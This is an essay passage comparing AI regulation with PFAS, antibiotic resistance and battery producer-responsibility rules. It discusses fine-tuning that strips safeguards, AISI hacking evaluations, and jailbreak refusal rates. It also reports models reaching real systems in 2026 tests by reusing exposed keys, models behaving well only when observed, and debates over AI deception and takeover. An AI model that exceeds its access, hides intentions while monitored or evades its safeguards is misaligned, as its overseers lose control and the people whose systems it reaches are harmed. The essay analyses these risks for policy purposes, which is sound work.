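AI-written code is harder to clean up than a set of keys, because other programs may depend on it. The risk comes from code that still runs after the only person who understood it has left. Doctorow's argument about upkeep applies here, but there seem to be no reliable figures on how much AI-written code people have abandoned, or on whether they abandon it more often than code they wrote themselves.

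The EU already has a form of producer responsibility for software. From December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws in most of the software and connected devices they sell there, normally for at least five years. The requirement applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code, which avoids the difficult question of who is to blame for a particular line. It also gives companies a reason not to sell more code than they can maintain. But the law doesn't cover programs that a company writes only for its own use, where forgotten AI-written tools are most likely to be, and it exempts much free, non-commercial software.

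### Could a developer have to take a model back?

Producer responsibility works for batteries because a regulator can find out who made them and how many each producer sold, and because used batteries can be returned by roughly the route they came. It is even easier to apply to a hosted model, since nothing has to be returned. A law could require the provider to give a minimum period of notice before retiring a model, store a copy for researchers, and cancel any keys it had issued.

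Taking back one copy of a published model does nothing about the others. But the Battery Regulation also covers altered products, and a company that turns old car batteries into storage units and sells them becomes their producer, with a producer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act contain a similar rule, under which someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

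This threshold misses the changes that matter most for safety. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), fine-tuning it on another 10 million takes less than a millionth of the original computing, and that can be enough to disable its safeguards. A much lower threshold would formally cover such changes, but it would also cover thousands of hobbyists and researchers, and people who strip out safeguards for criminal purposes would not register anyway.

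Even if developers can't take published models back, a government could charge them for releasing them. Battery producers pay fees based largely on weight, which is a fair guide to the cost of disposal. The cost of a published model depends mostly on rare misuse. If a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, a fair charge would be $10 million, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it would be $100,000. Nobody has the data to choose between those numbers. Battery producers can also pass their fees on to customers, whereas a developer that gives its model away can't. A large charge might stop universities and small companies from publishing models.

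The better argument for charging developers is that it could change what they build. Producer responsibility is supposed to reward companies for making batteries that are easier to take apart. For models, the charge could be lower if the developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because every copy of the model would keep the benefit of that filtering. To check the filtering, an inspector would have to examine the training data, which few developers now let outsiders see.

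## Properties of AI that none of the three histories has

A regulator who sets a limit for PFOA can count on the chemical behaving the same way next year. PFOA also doesn't target particular people, and it can't help with the clean-up. AI differs from chemicals, bacteria and batteries on all three points, although some of the differences are smaller than they first appear.

### A product that changes every few months

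The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has much less time to study a model than the C8 panel, which had seven years to study a molecule that never changed. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts.

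AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted weak path for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models have since broken into it in every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

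| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Assuming that AISI tested all three models in the same way, the results show how much one generation of models can differ from the last. They don't show what a criminal could do with the public versions, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

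In a second test of the same change, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller jump, from a 17 percent success rate on hard hacking challenges for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Arithmetic may explain part of the difference between the two tests. If an attack has 32 steps, each step works with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, the attack succeeds with probability p³². That is about 3 percent if each step works 90 percent of the time, 19 percent at 95 percent, and 72 percent at 99 percent. Real models can retry a failed step, so the formula is only an illustration, but it shows how steady improvement can look like a sudden jump in a test of complete attacks.

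Safeguards change between versions too. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who relied on a careful assessment of the danger from Sol would now be wrong about both Astra's abilities and how often it refuses to use them.

Regulators can use the trend in AI capabilities to plan, but they need a wide margin of safety because researchers have revised the trend sharply within three months. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.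 Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

Bacteria and batteries have also changed, but in more limited or slower ways than AI. A resistant staphylococcus mostly causes the same infections as before, though they are harder to treat, and the move from lead to lithium batteries took decades. A safety verdict on an AI system therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a rule that the developer must repeat the tests for each new version.

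### Uses that nobody can list

The hazards of an AI model depend much more on what people do with it than the hazards of a persistent chemical do. PFAS are in a huge range of products, but PFOA is the same substance in the liver whether it came from a factory or a frying pan. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a medical example. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on the doctor's diagnosis.

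No test of a general model would have revealed that fault, because it lay in how Epic had set up one prediction. Deliberate misuse is similarly hard to detect. A request to a model for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. A phishing email is harmful because of the rest of the attacker's plan, which the attacker can keep in other software. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model nobody can misuse is about as feasible as a computer nobody can misuse. Hazard identification, the first stage of the Red Book's procedure, would never be finished for a general model, because every new use can bring a new hazard.

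Like AI, electricity and computers don't come with a complete list of uses, and governments manage them by regulating particular uses. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same for AI, and point out that aviation regulators have held AI to their existing safety standards. This approach works best when people can trace the harm to the product. After a crash, investigators can usually work out whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media.

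Their approach suits hospitals and airlines, which hold licences that a regulator can withdraw. A thief who writes fraudulent emails has no licence to lose, so for such cases Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defences at the receiving end, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. These defences work whether or not the thief used AI.

### Harm that someone chooses

People who use AI to attack others choose the target and the time, and they stop if the attack isn't worth the effort. Toxicologists can draw a curve relating a chemical's dose to its harm because that harm, unlike the harm from such attacks, doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

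Suppose a type of break-in succeeds one time in 100 and then earns the attacker $20,000, so an attempt is worth $200 on average. GPT-6 Astra's runs against Zero Energy had a median cost of $429, and at that cost nobody who did the sums would try it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $168, it would be profitable to try it on every available target. A fall in cost of about 60 percent would therefore take the number of attacks from none to as many as the attackers can manage.

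The risk of getting caught has a similar effect. Let p be the chance that an attempt works, G the gain if it does, and C the cost to the attacker if it fails. The attempt pays on average if

p × G > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (G + C)

If an attacker loses four times as much from failure as they gain from success, an attack is worth trying only when its chance of success is above 80 percent. Raising that chance from 70 to 85 percent turns an attacker who does nothing into one who tries and usually succeeds. A graph of harm against ability would therefore be flat up to the 80 percent threshold and then jump.

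An attacker's threshold depends on how likely the attacker thinks detection is, so good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about behaviour without it. The threshold model for chemicals looks similar, but a chemical's threshold depends on the body and doesn't change when the patient is watched more closely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to AI systems that have goals of their own. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine testing whether Bob, a co-worker, would make a good dictator by first putting him in mock charge of a town. Bob might behave perfectly while the townspeople can still throw him out, and very differently once he commands an army. For the same reason, they don't expect the harm from AI to grow smoothly as it approaches superintelligence, by which they mean AI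 far more capable than humanity. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

AI systems already pursue goals in ways their operators did not intend. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The models were presumably trying to complete the tasks their testers had set, so these incidents are good evidence that AI can do damage while pursuing an assigned goal, but not that the models had plans of their own.

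Deliberate harm is sometimes predictable. Burglars choose their targets, but insurers can still price burglary because thousands of separate decisions add up to a fairly steady rate. Insurers should be able to do the same for fraud and routine hacking with AI. They cannot do it for an attack that only a handful of people, or a single AI system, could carry out, because there is no rate to measure until one has happened.

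### Dangers that appear overnight

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed", according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. The systems that rely on these methods became less safe, although nobody had changed them, because somebody now knew how to attack them. When a factory releases PFAS into a lake, the danger comes from the chemicals themselves. Their concentration rises a little each year, which water tests can detect, and a discovery about PFOA cannot make the PFOA already in a river more poisonous.

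In this episode, AI also revealed a danger before any attacker is publicly known to have exploited it. The companies promptly told the American government, which on December 2 called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years from now but will now finish it in the first half of 2027. They say they see no immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) read this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. DuPont had evidence about PFOA for decades before the public did, whereas here the public learned within months that there was a problem, though not what it was.

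The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how large a head start the defenders have. The statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. New standards also protect only what people encrypt from now on. If a weakness makes encrypted messages readable, anyone who copied old ones may be able to read them years later, and no one can recall those copies. That harm would be delayed in the ordinary sense, even though the discovery was sudden.

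Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new ability has little effect until people use it, which usually takes a long time. Electric motors did not raise productivity much for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around them. This is good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight. But in a later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption is therefore a weaker reason for reassurance about break-ins than about jobs.

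### Repairs by the same technology

An AI model that can find a security flaw can often help fix it, whereas PFAS are no help in removing PFAS. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks. Their best precedent is fuzzers themselves, which have long found flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match, and which anyone can download. Fuzzers have mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions were not smooth. In the early years of the internet, worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

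Whether repair keeps up depends on how fast people install the fixes. A version of the PFAS stock equation applies here:

known flaws still open = flaws found per month × months until the fix is installed

If people find 100 flaws a month and take three months to install each fix, 300 known flaws are unfixed at any time. If AI raises discovery to 1,000 a month and cuts the delay to one month, that number rises to 1,000 despite the faster repairs. Large technology companies can shorten the delay much further. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies often can't, and Kapoor and Narayanan name these as the places most at risk.

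In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks, though the attackers were using familiar weaknesses. It is too early to say whether the patches limited that rise.

AI can also repair some of the damage it causes, but not all of it. A better model can rewrite bad code, but it can't retrieve stolen medical records or undo what someone did on a chatbot's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI companies will use the promise of repair as an excuse to hurry ahead. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might ask to rush out an AI for pandemic defence. Such a request could be self-serving and still be sensible if the tool worked, so someone other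 than the company should judge whether it does.

### Restrictions on speech

Restrictions on AI that produces text may limit what people can say or read, as Bogen concedes in comparing AI to chemicals, whereas a ban on PFAS in ski wax does not. American history suggests that such restrictions would meet strong resistance. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions.

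Kapoor and Narayanan's other example is encryption. The federal government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A government that tried to ban the publication of model weights would probably face similar arguments, although weights are much harder to print than source code.

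The two authors call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they ask for. The proposed European restriction on PFAS has the first feature for many of the chemicals it covers, but it burdens the companies that make and use them and has gone through years of public procedure. A ban on open-weight models by executive order could have all three. Part of this difference comes from how governments act, so a legislature that debated an AI rule properly would remove some of it.

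Many useful rules for AI hardly affect speech. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators adopted new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading. They could set similar limits on what an AI agent may do with a bank account. Companies can also choose to withhold information, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their methods for attacking cryptography. That raises no constitutional problem, but it lets the companies decide what the public may know.

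### Gradual learning or a single decisive failure

These differences contribute to a larger dispute about whether past technologies are any guide to AI. The journalist Ezra Klein asked Narayanan about this in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They mean that people and institutions will shape its effects over decades and will learn from accidents, as they did with cars and aircraft. They do not mean that its effects will be small or, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains, predictable.

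Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, wherever it starts. For biological weapons, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For AI in general, it includes early warning systems, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected defence and must become central.

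Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of learning will fail when it matters most. They argue that developers can test their methods for controlling AI only before it is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work after that point, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newton's physics, which passed almost every test for two centuries but gives wrong answers close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They also doubt that developers learn enough from the failures they do see. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes down to the wiring, whereas AI companies mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. They propose stopping the development of more advanced AI.

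The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Barak agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe but rejects the sharp line between before and after. Barak expects many generations of Bobs, who will work as interns, then as managers, and perhaps then as mayors, and finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. People would see failures of growing size along the way. They might ignore these failures, but they would then have missed many chances to respond, not just one. Clara Collier made a similar argument in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*.

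Commenters on Barak's post answered that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. One of them supposed that AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study deceptive systems only below X, while the systems are still bad at deception, and would have to trust that their methods keep working up to Y. The disagreement therefore depends less on how fast AI improves than on whether bad intentions show up before AI becomes good at hiding them.

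In the experiments on conditional misalignment, some models passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a cue appeared. This supports the worry about tests, but those models were responding to patterns in their training data, and nothing suggests that they were waiting for an opportunity. When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' minds, one commenter wanted to see models fail almost no safety tests on tasks within their abilities. Astra is far from that standard, since it still fails to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. That is an improvement from 59 percent, but about one failure in 12 is a lot if an attacker can keep trying.

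Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They argue that no company would give an AI system important powers before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be taken out of use. This argument is convincing for clumsy systems but less so for a system that behaves well because it is being observed. They regard such behavior as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect. A review in Lawfare finds Yudkowsky and Soares's case unproven too, because it depends on open questions such as how hard alignment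 is and whether a misaligned AI could overpower humanity.

Antibiotic resistance, PFAS and batteries fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. All three problems developed slowly enough for people to notice, argue and adjust. Denmark cut antibiotic use on its farms, PFOS levels in American blood fell steeply, and European battery makers now pay for collection. People often learned late, and many died, but society survived each mistake and could try something else.

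None of this tests Yudkowsky and Soares's view. They do not claim that antibiotics or batteries could have ended humanity, so people's survival of them doesn't count against the claim about AI. Their argument depends on planning as the cause, and bacteria, chemicals and batteries cannot plan. By Hesse's standard, that missing cause rules the three histories out as analogies for this particular danger. The historical record is also a biased sample, because nobody would have survived to record a disaster that killed everyone.

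Yudkowsky and Soares's own comparisons deserve the same scrutiny. Newton's physics shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often that happens, and many theories and machines have worked in conditions their makers had not tried. Bob the dictator is a better analogy because it includes a mechanism: Bob behaves differently once he can get away with it. But the analogy can't establish whether AI systems will have intentions of that kind, which is a question about AI.

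In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. That narrows the gap between the two camps in theory, but they still recommend conflicting policies. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open-weight releases because these spread defensive tools and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, though they admit that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected, but a government that does so can't recall models already released, only stop new releases. A halt to development is easier to reverse, but in the meantime people would go without the treatments, tools and repairs that better AI might have provided, and governments would have to enforce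 the halt on rivals with strong reasons to cheat.
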